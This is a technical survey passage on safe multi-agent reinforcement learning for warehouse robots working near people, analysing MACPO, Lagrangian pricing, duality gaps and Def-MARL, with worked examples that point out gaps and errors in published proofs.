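A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

Each term is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over what the agents after it usually do. Suppose two robots at a crossing have an expected team return of 5. If robot 1 goes and robot 2 behaves as usual, the expected return is 6, a gain of 1. If robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, the expected return is 8, a further gain of 2. The joint advantage is the sum of the two gains, 3. The proof only requires writing the joint advantage as a sum of differences in which the intermediate values cancel, so the result holds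 in every cooperative Markov game.

The lemma leads to a training scheme in which the robots update in a random order. Each robot maximises its own term minus a penalty for the size of its policy change, given the new policies of the robots that updated before it. A robot can make its contribution zero by keeping its current policy, so the total is never negative. Kuba and colleagues prove from this that the joint return never falls between updates. They also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria, in which no single robot can raise the team's return by changing its own policy. An equilibrium can still be much worse than the best joint policy.

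These theorems assume that agents choose every action with at least some small probability η in every state, including dangerous actions such as driving at a worker. A team that satisfies this assumption can therefore meet a limit on average cost, but it cannot rule out dangerous actions.

The practical versions are HATRPO, which uses an average KL limit, and HAPPO, which uses PPO's clipping. Neither requires the robots to share one neural network, as many MAPPO implementations do. Sharing can greatly reduce performance when robots need different roles. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, the first half of a team must choose one of two actions and the second half the other. If all the agents share one policy, the best they can do is choose at random, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ for n agents, or one time in eight for four agents.

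### MACPO: adding the budgets

Kuba and colleagues left safety constraints to future work, and Gu and colleagues added them in MACPO by combining the one-at-a-time scheme with CPO. To simplify the notation, suppose each robot i has one cost, with expected discounted total J_Cⁱ(π) and budget cᵢ. Robot i's cost advantage Aᵢ(s, aᵢ) depends on its own action and averages over the other robots' actions under their old policies. The surrogate cost Lᵢ(πᵢ′) is the average of this advantage over states visited under the old joint policy and actions drawn from robot i's new policy.

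The central lemma bounds the cost after all the robots have changed:

J_Cⁱ(π′) ≤ J_Cⁱ(π) + Lᵢ(πᵢ′) + νᵢ × Σₕ D(πₕ, πₕ′), with νᵢ = 4γ max|Aᵢ| / (1 − γ)².

D is the largest KL divergence across states, and the sum runs over all the robots. A change by any robot therefore reduces every robot's safety margin.

An update then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm computes the reward and cost advantages for the current joint policy and draws a random order.
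2. For the robot whose turn it is, the algorithm works out the safe update set. A policy belongs to this set if the right-hand side of the lemma, counting the changes made so far in this round, stays within the robot's own budget. The change must also be small enough that no other robot's bound goes over budget.
3. The robot takes the policy in this set that gives the largest reward term minus the penalty for change.
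4. The next robot repeats steps 2 and 3 with what remains of the margins.

Gu and colleagues prove that, for every joint policy πₖ in the resulting sequence, J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) and J_Cⁱ(πₖ) ≤ cᵢ for every robot. The reward and safety conditions can be met together because keeping the old policy is always an option in step 3.

### How loose the bound is

With γ = 0.99 and max|Aᵢ| = 1,

ν = 4 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.01² = 39,600.

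If the robots' changes add up to a KL divergence of 0.01, the last term of the lemma is 396. If each step costs at most 1, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is higher than any cost the robots could incur.

A KL divergence of 0.01 is a modest change. A robot that waits and goes equally often would shift to going about 57 per cent of the time. To keep the last term down to 0.1, the four robots' divergences must total no more than 0.0000025. Divided equally, that lets each robot move from 50 per cent to about 50.06 per cent, so an algorithm that obeyed the theorem would be safe mainly because it hardly learned anything.

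*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a tighter inequality that halves ν to 19,800. The same policy change then adds 198 to the bound, still about twice the largest possible cost. Much of the looseness comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which covers the case where a small change in behaviour leads the team into much worse states and keeps it there. A lower γ would shrink the bound, but it would also give later injuries less weight.

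### An error in the published proof

A more basic problem is that the lemma's proof applies a single-agent inequality to the joint policy, which requires the cost advantage of the joint action. Gu and colleagues instead use Aᵢ(s, aᵢ), which averages over the other robots' old policies. Once those policies change, the two advantages are no longer equal on average.

In a small example, robot 1 is parked behind a worker and can choose only the colour of its status light. Robot 2 can wait or advance. Whenever it advances, the worker backs into robot 1 on the next step, and robot 1's cost for that step is 1. If robot 2 advances on 1 per cent of steps, robot 1's expected discounted cost is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, just within a budget of 1. The light's colour does not affect contacts, so robot 1's cost advantage is zero everywhere, which makes its surrogate cost and ν zero too. If robot 2 starts to advance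 on 2 per cent of steps, robot 1's cost doubles to 1.98, even though the lemma implies that it cannot rise, whatever robot 2 does.

Gu and colleagues say that one agent's action can affect another's later costs through the next state, and give the example of a car that runs a red light and causes trouble for the traffic behind it, but the lemma omits this effect. Zhao and colleagues make the same substitution in their derivation.

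Treating costs the same way as reward would repair the theorem. The advantage decomposition lemma holds for costs too, so each robot in turn could check how its change affects every robot's cost, given the changes already made. A robot could still always pass this check by leaving its policy unchanged, and the rest of the proof would hold. The repaired version needs cost critics that take the joint action as input, and its constant ν must use the largest joint advantage, so its bound is no tighter.

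### What the practical algorithm keeps

The exact procedure requires the largest KL divergence over all states, which nobody can compute for a realistic robot. Practical MACPO replaces that maximum with an average over sampled states and drops the ν term from the cost constraint. It then uses Taylor expansions to approximate reward and cost as linear in the network's weights and the KL divergence as quadratic. These approximations are accurate only for small steps, so the algorithm tests the proposed step on the sampled data and shortens it until the estimated constraints hold.

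Sometimes no step satisfies the approximate constraints, so the algorithm takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and changes the policy in the direction that reduces the estimated cost fastest. This situation cannot arise in the exact procedure, but Zhao and colleagues report that it arises often in MACPO and that the recovery steps waste samples.

The change from a maximum to an average matters most for rare situations, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf. Suppose a robot brakes 99 per cent of the time in that situation, and an update cuts this to 1 per cent. The KL divergence there is about 4.5. If the situation makes up one step in a thousand, it adds 0.0045 to the average, which is within the limit of 0.0065 that Gu and colleagues used for their simulated walking robots. The surrogate cost might reflect the change, but only if the sampled data include enough of these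 encounters and the critic has learned how dangerous they are.

The updates also become noisier in large teams. To account for the robots that have already updated, the algorithm multiplies together the ratios of their new to old action probabilities. In a team of ten, if nine robots each change the probability of their sampled action by 20 per cent in the same direction, the product for the last robot is 5.2 if the probabilities rose and 0.13 if they fell. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) identifies this noise as a general weakness of sequential updates.

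Neither of the theorem's two guarantees therefore applies to the algorithm that people can run. That algorithm keeps the general design, which is sensible, and has performed well in simulation. In their survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that constrained multi-agent learning has safety guarantees in theory but not in practice.

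### Simpler and more local successors

Zhao and colleagues designed their method, MAFOCOPS, to avoid MACPO's second-order calculations. It first finds the best new policy without regard to whether a neural network can represent it. That policy has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp( (reward advantage − w × cost advantage) / λ ).

Here w is the weight on cost, and λ controls how far the policy moves. With w = 4 and λ = 1, the update multiplies the old probability of an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5 by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The method then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy. It raises w when the estimated cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise.

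Zhao and colleagues prove that the formula gives the optimal update when the current policy is feasible. For the worst-case cost they rely on MACPO's lemma, so their bound has the same error. The bound also applies to the ideal policy rather than to the network trained to match it, so they call it approximate. Training partly addresses the problem of rare situations by skipping any sampled state in which the policy has already changed too much. This limits what the algorithm learns from that state, but updates based on other states can still change the robot's behaviour there, because they all adjust the same network. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses only first-order information, but for a single agent.

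Other researchers have tried to avoid needing a critic that covers the whole team. In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) let each agent learn from its neighbours within κ links of a network. This relies on influence fading with distance. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023), which has no safety constraints, proves for a similar scheme that the error in the policy gradient is of order φ₀^κ, with φ₀ below 1. If φ₀ is 0.5, each extra link halves the error bound. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) applies the same κ-link limit to constrained problems.

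Zhang and colleagues bound the information lost by ignoring distant agents, add this to the trust-region bound and prove a performance guarantee for the resulting local updates. Their practical algorithm is a local version of MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues proposed alongside MACPO and which penalises cost. The assumption that agents influence each other less with distance is reasonable for robots that affect only their immediate surroundings. It is less reasonable in a warehouse where people walk about, because a worker delayed by one robot may hurry into an aisle at the other end of the building, among robots that are not neighbours of the first.

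### What the theorem requires when a person is present

MACPO's theorem is attractive mainly because it covers every policy tried during training. If the robots learn in a simulator, only the final policy can endanger a worker. The guarantee would be most valuable for robots that keep learning on the warehouse floor, but its assumptions are also hardest to meet there.

The proof assumes that the first joint policy is already within every budget. A comment in Gu and colleagues' pseudocode allows unsafe starting policies, and their experiments use them, but the proof does not cover that case. Someone must therefore establish that the robots are safe enough before training begins. If contacts occur independently at a constant rate, 30 shifts without one are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per shift. A budget of 0.001 requires about 3,000 contact-free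 shifts. A policy that keeps the robots parked would easily meet the budgets, but it would provide almost no data on what happens when they move.

The proof also assumes that the expected costs and advantages are known exactly. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 contacts per shift, right at the budget, and the algorithm updates after every ten shifts. About 37 per cent of these ten-shift batches will contain no contact. An estimate based only on such a batch would be zero, and the algorithm would act as if the whole budget were available. A critic trained on earlier batches would help, though its estimates would partly reflect policies that the robots no longer follow.

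The theorem's policies take the full state as input, but the practical algorithm gives each actor only its own observations. A robot at a blind corner cannot tell whether anyone is there, so it has to choose one speed for both cases and may be unable to make the update that the theorem prescribes for each state.

Gu and colleagues define each cost as depending on only one robot's action. Their definition therefore excludes team costs, which can represent harm from a combination of actions. Handling team costs requires the joint cost advantages of the repaired proof.

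The assumption of fixed dynamics is the most serious. The theorem compares the old and new policies under the same transition probabilities, which include the worker's behaviour. Suppose robots pass a worker 100 times per shift, the worker steps out in front of them on 2 per cent of passes, and the robots fail to stop in time on 5 per cent of those occasions. That gives 0.1 contacts per shift, which equals the budget. An update reduces the failure rate to 4 per cent, which would lower contacts to 0.08 if the worker behaved as before. Over the following weeks, however, the worker notices that the robots stop more reliably and begins to step out on 10 per cent of passes. Contacts rise to 0.4 per shift, four times the budget.

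If a slight change in the worker's behaviour shifts the probabilities of the next state by a total variation distance of 0.001 at each step, the expected discounted cost can change by up to γ × 0.001 / (1 − γ)², or 9.9 out of a possible 100. Most changes in a worker's habits will have much smaller effects than this worst case, and some will reduce the cost. But the theorem does not limit how far the worker's behaviour may shift.

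Kuba and colleagues introduced one-at-a-time updates because each agent's learning changes the problem for the others. The scheme works among robots because each robot's update uses the exact new policies of the robots updated before it. A worker can adapt at any time, and the algorithm has no access to the worker's new policy. It could re-estimate the costs after the worker adapts, but it could detect the higher contact rate only from contacts that had already happened.

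## Proofs about pricing cost with a multiplier

MACPO restricts each policy update so that cost stays within budget. Most other methods for constrained teams leave updates unrestricted and instead subtract cost times a multiplier from the reward. They raise the multiplier when the team goes over budget, so designers do not have to guess the right penalty in advance. In theory, this works only if some multiplier gives the penalized problem the same optimal value as the constrained one. Such a multiplier exists for a single agent under mild conditions, but *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that it may not exist for a team whose members choose independently. Other published theorems seem to contradict this result, and the disagreement depends mostly on what the agents can coordinate on.

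### How the price adjusts

The method maximises the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − c ),

where J is expected reward, J_C expected cost and c the budget. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates:

1. With the price fixed, the agents learn by an ordinary method such as MAPPO, except that a step with reward r and cost C now counts as r − λC.
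2. With the policy fixed, the algorithm estimates the average cost and changes the price to max(0, λ + β(J_C(π) − c)), where β is a step size.

If the robots average 0.3 contacts per shift against a budget of 0.1, and β is 10, the penalty for each contact rises by 2 points. The penalty usually starts at zero, so early in training the agents learn as if harm did not matter.

Let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian L that any policy can reach with multiplier λ. It is at least as high as the reward of the best policy within budget, because L is never less than the reward for such a policy. The lowest d(λ) over all multipliers is therefore the closest upper bound on that reward that this method can give. The difference between the bound and the reward is the duality gap, and "strong duality" means that the gap is zero.

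Most of the theorems also assume Slater's condition, that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. This keeps the optimal multiplier finite. For example, if a policy's cost is 0.5 below the limit, and no policy earns more than 1 point of reward above it, the optimal multiplier is at most 1 / 0.5 = 2. No policy can have a cost below a limit of zero, which is one reason such limits make training unstable.

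Even a perfectly chosen multiplier controls only the quantity in the constraint formula. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the method limits a discounted sum, and that it is not obvious what this limit implies for the original safety requirement.

### Three methods for teams

MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues proposed alongside MACPO, builds the price into MAPPO's clipped update. The robots update one at a time in random order, and each has a multiplier for each of its own costs. For every sampled action, the algorithm computes a priced advantage,

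M = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage,

and uses M in the clipped objective where MAPPO would use the reward advantage. The algorithm raises a robot's multiplier when its estimated cost is over budget and lowers it when there is room.

The multiplier method needs only first-order gradients, so it is much easier to run than MACPO. But MACPO's theorem does not cover it, because an update can push the team's cost above its limit while the multiplier is still too small.

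Lu, Zhang and colleagues proposed Safe Dec-PG in 2021 for agents that have no central trainer and exchange information with neighbours in a communication network. The agents alternate between gradient steps on the policy and on the multiplier. As Chen and colleagues note, the convergence proof shows only that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. It does not establish how much reward the final policy earns or how far it may exceed the cost limit.

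CMIX, by Liu, Geng and colleagues (2021), extends the value-based method QMIX to teams of agents that act under constraints and have partial observations. It limits the cost at each step as well as the discounted total, which is closer to what a person nearby would want than a limit on the total alone.

### Why pricing is exact for one agent

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for a single agent with bounded rewards, given Slater's condition. Expected reward is a complicated function of a policy's action probabilities, so the proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares.

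The occupation measures also form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them belongs to some policy. If one policy spends 80 per cent of its time moving and another spends 20 per cent, there is a policy that spends 50 per cent and whose reward and cost are halfway between theirs. The constrained problem then maximises a linear function over a convex set with linear limits, and pricing cost with a multiplier is exact for such problems. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear program, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) shows in restating the result.

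Paternain and colleagues show that the theorem holds approximately for neural networks. If a network's action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most ε in total in every state, its occupation measure differs by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1. For a team, *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) shows that the robots' individual errors add up in the worst case, so four such networks could be off by 0.4. It adds these errors to any duality gap the team already has.

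### Two robots for which no price is exact

Suppose two robots each choose to advance or wait. The team earns a reward of 1 if both advance, and incurs a cost of 1 if at least one advances. The average cost may not exceed 0.5.

If the robots act independently and each advances with probability p, the cost is the chance that at least one advances, 1 − (1 − p)². Staying within budget requires p ≤ 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. The reward, p², is then at most about 0.086, and unequal probabilities give less.

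The priced problem gives a much higher figure. The table shows reward − λ(cost − 0.5) for each joint action.

| Joint action | Reward | Cost | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both advance | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One advances | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The column for λ = 1 has the smallest maximum, 0.5, which always advancing and always waiting both reach. Using the multiplier therefore suggests that the team can earn 0.5 within budget, but independent robots can earn at most 0.086, so the duality gap is about 0.414.

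A shared coin flip closes the gap. If both robots advance on heads and wait on tails, their average reward and average cost are both 0.5. Robots that choose independently cannot match this, because if each advances half the time, one will often advance alone.

Chen and colleagues show that this difficulty is general. In every state, a product policy must give each joint action a probability equal to the product of the robots' separate probabilities. The coin flip violates this requirement because both robots advance with probability 0.5, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.25. The requirement adds quadratic equations that make the set of occupation measures non-convex, so the single-agent proof no longer applies. The gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy needs coordinated randomness.

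Their example has two agents that each pick 0 or 1 and earn 1 when they match. With γ = 0.5, the discounted total is at most 2. Two constraints require matches on 0 and matches on 1 to each contribute at least 0.125. If the agents choose independently and their policies don't change over time, they can earn at most 1.25, while the priced problem gives 2, a gap of 0.75.

Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, reach the same conclusion for a wider class of games. In a potential game, there is a single function for all agents such that when one agent changes its policy, its expected reward changes by the same amount as the function. Teams with a shared reward and some models of traffic congestion are special cases. In the counterexample from Alatur, He and colleagues' 2023 preprint, the best safe reward is about 3.09,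 but the value from the multiplier method is 3.5. Two policies are optimal at the right multiplier, and one of them breaks the limit.

### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, state that strong duality holds for teams with partial observations, even when each agent randomises independently. The theorem requires finitely many actions, a countable set of observations, bounded constraint costs and an objective cost bounded from below. Slater's condition then guarantees that an optimal multiplier exists. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) repeats the theorem for bounded costs and uses it to build a learning framework with centralised training and decentralised execution (CTDE).

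Part of the disagreement comes from the policies each theorem allows. Chen and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current state, while Khan and Subramanian let agents use their whole history, which includes how many steps have passed. Agents can use this step count instead of randomizing. In the example by Chen and colleagues, the agents can agree to pick 1 on the fourth step and 0 on all the others. The fourth step has weight 0.5³ = 0.125, so this plan meets both constraints and earns the full 2. If the two robots in the illustration repeat their choice with γ = 0.99, they can wait on the first step and then alternate between advancing together and waiting together. Their average reward and cost, weighted by the discount, are both 0.497.

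But a clock is not always enough. With γ = 0.4, the first step carries 60 per cent of the total weight. To earn 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, the robots must never advance alone, so at each step it must be certain either that both advance or that both wait. Advancing on the first step costs 0.6, and waiting leaves at most 0.4 to earn, so neither choice works. The gap is therefore positive, although this problem meets all the conditions of the 2023 theorem.

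The proof misapplies a minimax theorem, which requires a convex set of policies. It treats the set of independent mixtures as convex, but choosing between two such mixtures takes a shared random draw, so the result is no longer independent. Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, now say that strong duality may fail when agents randomise independently. They also prove that it makes no difference whether each agent draws its whole policy in advance or randomises at every step, as long as the draws are independent.

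If the team draws its joint policy with a shared random signal, the occupation measures again form a convex set, and with bounded costs and Slater's condition the single-agent argument applies. The robots need only a common random number, which they could receive before a shift begins, and do not have to share what they see. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the learning algorithms with the strongest guarantees for games with differing rewards already return policies that need a shared random seed in operation.

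The randomness can also come from the environment. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the duality gap is zero for a single agent with deterministic policies if the problem is non-atomic, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability. A deterministic joint policy is always a product policy, because each robot's action is a fixed function of the state, so a team whose robots all see the full state would also have no gap under the theorem's assumptions. This argument does not cover robots working between tall shelves, because they see different things.

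| Policies allowed | Duality gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, random choices | zero | Paternain and colleagues |
| One agent, deterministic choices | zero if the problem is non-atomic | *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* |
| Team, independent choices from the current state | can be positive | Chen and colleagues, Alatur and colleagues |
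| Team, independent choices from each agent's history | can be positive | Khan and Subramanian |
| Team, shared random signal | zero with bounded costs and Slater's condition | follows from the convexity result of Khan and Subramanian |

All these results assume that the transition probabilities, and therefore the worker's behaviour, are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that even one agent can have a positive gap if designers know these probabilities only within a range and want a policy that holds up in the worst case. In its example, the gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A robot beside a worker whose habits are uncertain can therefore face such a gap, whether or not it has teammates.

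A shared coin also satisfies the theorem by keeping the average cost exactly on budget, but it protects the worker less than that average suggests. If the two robots flip it once per shift, they incur the cost at every step of half the shifts and at no step of the others.

### What happens in training

In the illustration, suppose the multiplier starts at zero, β = 0.1, and the robots find the best policy for each value of the multiplier. At first they always advance, which incurs twice the permitted cost, so each update raises the multiplier by 0.05. After 20 updates it reaches 1 and hovers there, while the team switches between always advancing and always waiting. Whenever training stops, the final policy either incurs twice the permitted cost or is useless because the robots never advance.

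The team is still over budget if each robot averages its own two policies. Each robot then advances half the time, independently of the other, so the team earns a reward of 0.25 at a cost of 0.75.

Oscillation can occur without a gap. For example, a single robot that earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it advances, with a budget of 0.5, also switches between always advancing and always waiting as the price crosses 1. More generally, even at the right price, a policy that is optimal for the priced problem may break the limits, as Khan and Subramanian point out in their second 2023 paper. The single robot can average its two policies to get the best safe one, but for an independent team with a gap, no policy within budget attains the priced value.

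The problem remains when policies change gradually, as neural networks do in practice, instead of jumping between extremes. The best independent policy in the illustration is a stationary point at λ = 0.414, where a robot gains nothing by changing its behaviour while its partner advances 29.3 per cent of the time. If the partner advances slightly more often, the robot gains by advancing more too, and then so does the partner, while a slight decrease makes both drift towards waiting. Gradient updates therefore move away from the best policy. Always waiting with λ = 0 is also a stationary point, so a proof of convergence to stationary points, such as the one for Safe Dec-PG, would not rule out a team that never moves.

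Chen and colleagues ran the alternating method on their matching example. The agents switched between always picking 0 and always picking 1. Each policy breaks one of the constraints, so the team would have been unsafe whenever the method was stopped.

They also give a bound for the general case. If training stops at a randomly chosen update, the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, while the weighted constraint violation shrinks at the same rate only down to twice the duality gap. The bound on violation is too optimistic as stated, because it counts each over-budget policy in full, with no offset from under-budget ones. The single-robot example above has no duality gap, yet about half its policies remain over budget by 0.5 however long training lasts. The proof uses a new comparison multiplier for every update, although an earlier step requires the same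 one throughout. The argument does support a weaker bound on the violation averaged over all updates, but safe and unsafe policies cancel out in that average, so it offers little assurance to a worker who meets only the final policy.

### Learning without a price

Chen and colleagues propose a method that avoids the duality gap by not using a multiplier. At each update, the agents check the constraints. If one is violated by more than a set tolerance, they work on reducing that violation and ignore reward. Otherwise they improve reward. On the matching example, this method converges close to the best independent policy if it starts from suitable policies.

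The alternative to pricing also has a weakness, because each agent judges its actions separately and the error bound grows with the difference between the joint advantage and the sum of the agents' separate advantages. In a second example, two agents must make the same choice almost all the time. If their probabilities of picking 0 initially sum to 1, the updates preserve that sum, and the safety score never exceeds 1, well short of the required 1.8. The pricing method solves this example in one iteration, but neither approach is better in general.

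Alatur and colleagues replace pricing for the whole team with a method called CA-CMPG, for constrained potential games with finitely many states and actions:

1. The agents start from a joint policy that meets every constraint.
2. Each agent in turn works out its best policy within the constraints while the others keep theirs fixed.
3. The team adopts only the change that brings the largest improvement.
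4. The process stops when no agent can improve by more than a small amount.

Each agent solves a single-agent problem, for which strong duality holds, and every joint policy along the way stays within the limits. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium among policies that satisfy the constraints. As in MACPO, the agents' changes are compatible because the agents take turns making them.

The equilibrium may be poor. If the two robots in the illustration start by waiting, neither can gain any reward by advancing alone, so the method stops immediately. The robots are safe, but they make no deliveries and their reward is zero.

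The method also needs a lot of data when the agents do not know the game. With a simulator that can start from any state, the bound on the number of samples grows with the eighth power of the run length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 256. If the agents must also stay safe while exploring, the bound grows with the tenth power, and doubling the length multiplies it by 1,024. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) proves that agents can reach approximate constrained equilibria by learning independently, without taking turns.

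Both results require a potential function that covers every agent, so they may not apply when one of the agents is a person. For example, there may be no such function if a worker wants more distance from the robots and the robots want to save time. Designers can instead treat the worker as part of the environment, but then the constraints hold only for the worker behaviour assumed in the model.

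## Proofs for training toward no violation at any step

A designer who wants no contact at all could set the cost budget to zero, but the multiplier method then becomes unstable. Other methods limit the worst violation at any step instead of the total over a run. Their theorems guarantee safety at every step if the algorithm computes values exactly and has a correct model of how everything in the environment can move. But neural networks only approximate these values, and nobody knows exactly how a worker will move.

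### A multiplier that can only rise

Let h(x) be the violation in state x, positive when the state is unsafe and negative when it is safe with some margin. For example, if the robots must stay half a metre from a worker, h is 0.5 minus the distance in metres. The total violation over a run is the sum of max{0, h(x)} over its steps, which is never negative. With a budget of zero, the update λ + β(J_C − 0) therefore never lowers the multiplier λ.

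Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, point out that the penalty's effect on the policy grows in proportion to λ, so late in training one small violation can cause a very large update. They also note that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian updates λ with a step size of only 10⁻⁷. This avoids the instability but leaves λ close to its starting value, so the designer is again guessing a fixed penalty.

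### The epigraph form

Their alternative, Def-MARL, puts a ceiling on what the task may cost. Let J(π) be the total task cost of a policy, such as time and energy, and H(π) its worst violation at any step. The aim is the lowest J with H ≤ 0. The epigraph form looks for the smallest number z such that

min over π of max{ H(π), J(π) − z } ≤ 0.

The maximum is at most zero only if the policy is safe and its task cost is no higher than z. The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph.

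| Policy | Task cost | Worst violation | Maximum at z = 12 | Maximum at z = 14 | Maximum at z = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 14 | −0.1 | 2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Slow | 20 | −0.5 | 8 | 6 | −0.5 |

At z = 12 every entry is positive, so no safe policy has a low enough cost. The smallest z that works is 14, which gives the moderate policy, the safe policy with the lowest cost.

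With a multiplier λ on positive violations, the objective is 10 + 0.2λ for the fast policy and 14 for the moderate one, so training selects the moderate policy only when λ exceeds 20. If λ starts at zero and β = 0.1, reaching 20 takes 1,000 updates. If the fast policy's violation were 0.02 instead of 0.2, λ would have to exceed 200, which would take 100,000 updates. The epigraph form would still give 14. A large z also does not produce large gradients, because z is subtracted from the task cost and does not multiply anything.

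### Training and running Def-MARL

Def-MARL trains one policy for all values of z. Each training run begins from a random state with a random z, and every actor receives z along with its own observation. The number works like a spending allowance: after a step with task cost l, the remaining allowance is z′ = z − l. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value then satisfies

V(x, z) = max{ h(x), V(x′, z′) },

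so the critics can learn from single steps and do not need complete runs. A central critic estimates the remaining task cost, and a local one estimates each agent's worst future violation. The actors learn by MAPPO's clipped update. When z is generous, the violation is the larger term and training reduces it. When z is tight, training reduces the task cost instead. The same network therefore learns a range of behaviour, from reckless at low z to very cautious at high z.

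In operation, each robot keeps its local critic and searches for the smallest zᵢ at which that critic predicts no violation. The robots then exchange these numbers and all use the largest. If a robot in an empty aisle computes 12 and one beside a worker computes 17, both act with z = 17.

The main theorem states that this largest zᵢ equals the z that a central planner would choose, provided that no two values of z lead to the same task cost. The first half of the proof correctly shows, for exact values, that no safe policy has a lower task cost than the one the central planner selects. The second half shows that raising z does not increase the *team's* worst violation, but wrongly concludes that the same holds for each robot separately. Suppose the search covers three values of z, and the best policy for each gives these results.

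| z | Task cost | Robot 1's worst violation | Robot 2's worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 12 | 12 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 16 | 16 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The team's worst violation falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to −0.3 as z rises, which is what the proof requires. Robot 1 reports 10 and robot 2 reports 12, so both use the larger value, 12. Robot 1 is unsafe at that value, perhaps because it is swerving to make room for robot 2. A central planner would choose 16. The theorem holds if raising z never increases any single robot's violation. Otherwise, the robots could search together for the smallest z that all of them report as safe, but this takes more messages. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) applies the epigraph form to a robot working with a human operator. It uses the same largest-z rule and describes the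 underlying relation as only approximate.

The theorem also assumes that a robot's worst future violation depends only on what that robot observes now, but it depends on the whole state, including a worker who is still behind a shelf. By default, Def-MARL skips the exchange, so each robot acts on its own zᵢ. Skipping it made little difference in simulation, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of optimality may then fail.

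### States from which a team can stay safe

No value of z helps if every policy leads to a violation. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If it is heading for a rack 0.8 metres away, it can no longer avoid a collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a similar example, a robot heading for a wall, to explain why safety depends on speed as well as position.

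A controlled invariant set leaves out such states. Every state in the set satisfies the constraints and has some action that leads to another state in the set, so a team that starts inside can stay safe forever. Control barrier functions, which many runtime filters use, describe these sets with a formula.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, give a method for teams to find such a set while they learn a task. They work with a safety margin m(x), which is non-negative when the state is safe. The safety value of a joint policy is the lowest discounted margin along the run,

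V(x) = min over t of γᵗ⁺¹ m(xₜ).

Discounting is less of a problem here than in an expected cost. With γ = 0.99, a margin of −1 at step 500 gives a safety value of about −0.0065, which is still negative, so the method correctly classifies the starting state as unsafe.

Each robot has two policies, one for safety and one for the task, and the method repeats the following steps:

1. The algorithm computes the safety value of the current joint safety policy. The states with a value of at least zero form the current invariant set.
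2. The robots update their safety policies one at a time, in random order. Each picks the action with the highest safety value in every state, given the latest policies of the others.
3. Inside the updated set, the robots take turns to improve their task policies, using only actions that keep the team in the set.
4. Outside the set, the robots ignore reward and follow their safety policies.

If four robots have ten actions each, taking turns requires comparing 40 actions per state instead of 10,000 joint actions. The safety value never falls from one round to the next, so the set never shrinks. Step 3 always leaves each robot at least one permitted action, because the robot's existing action remains safe after the earlier robots' changes. Unlike MACPO, the method does not need to start from a safe policy.

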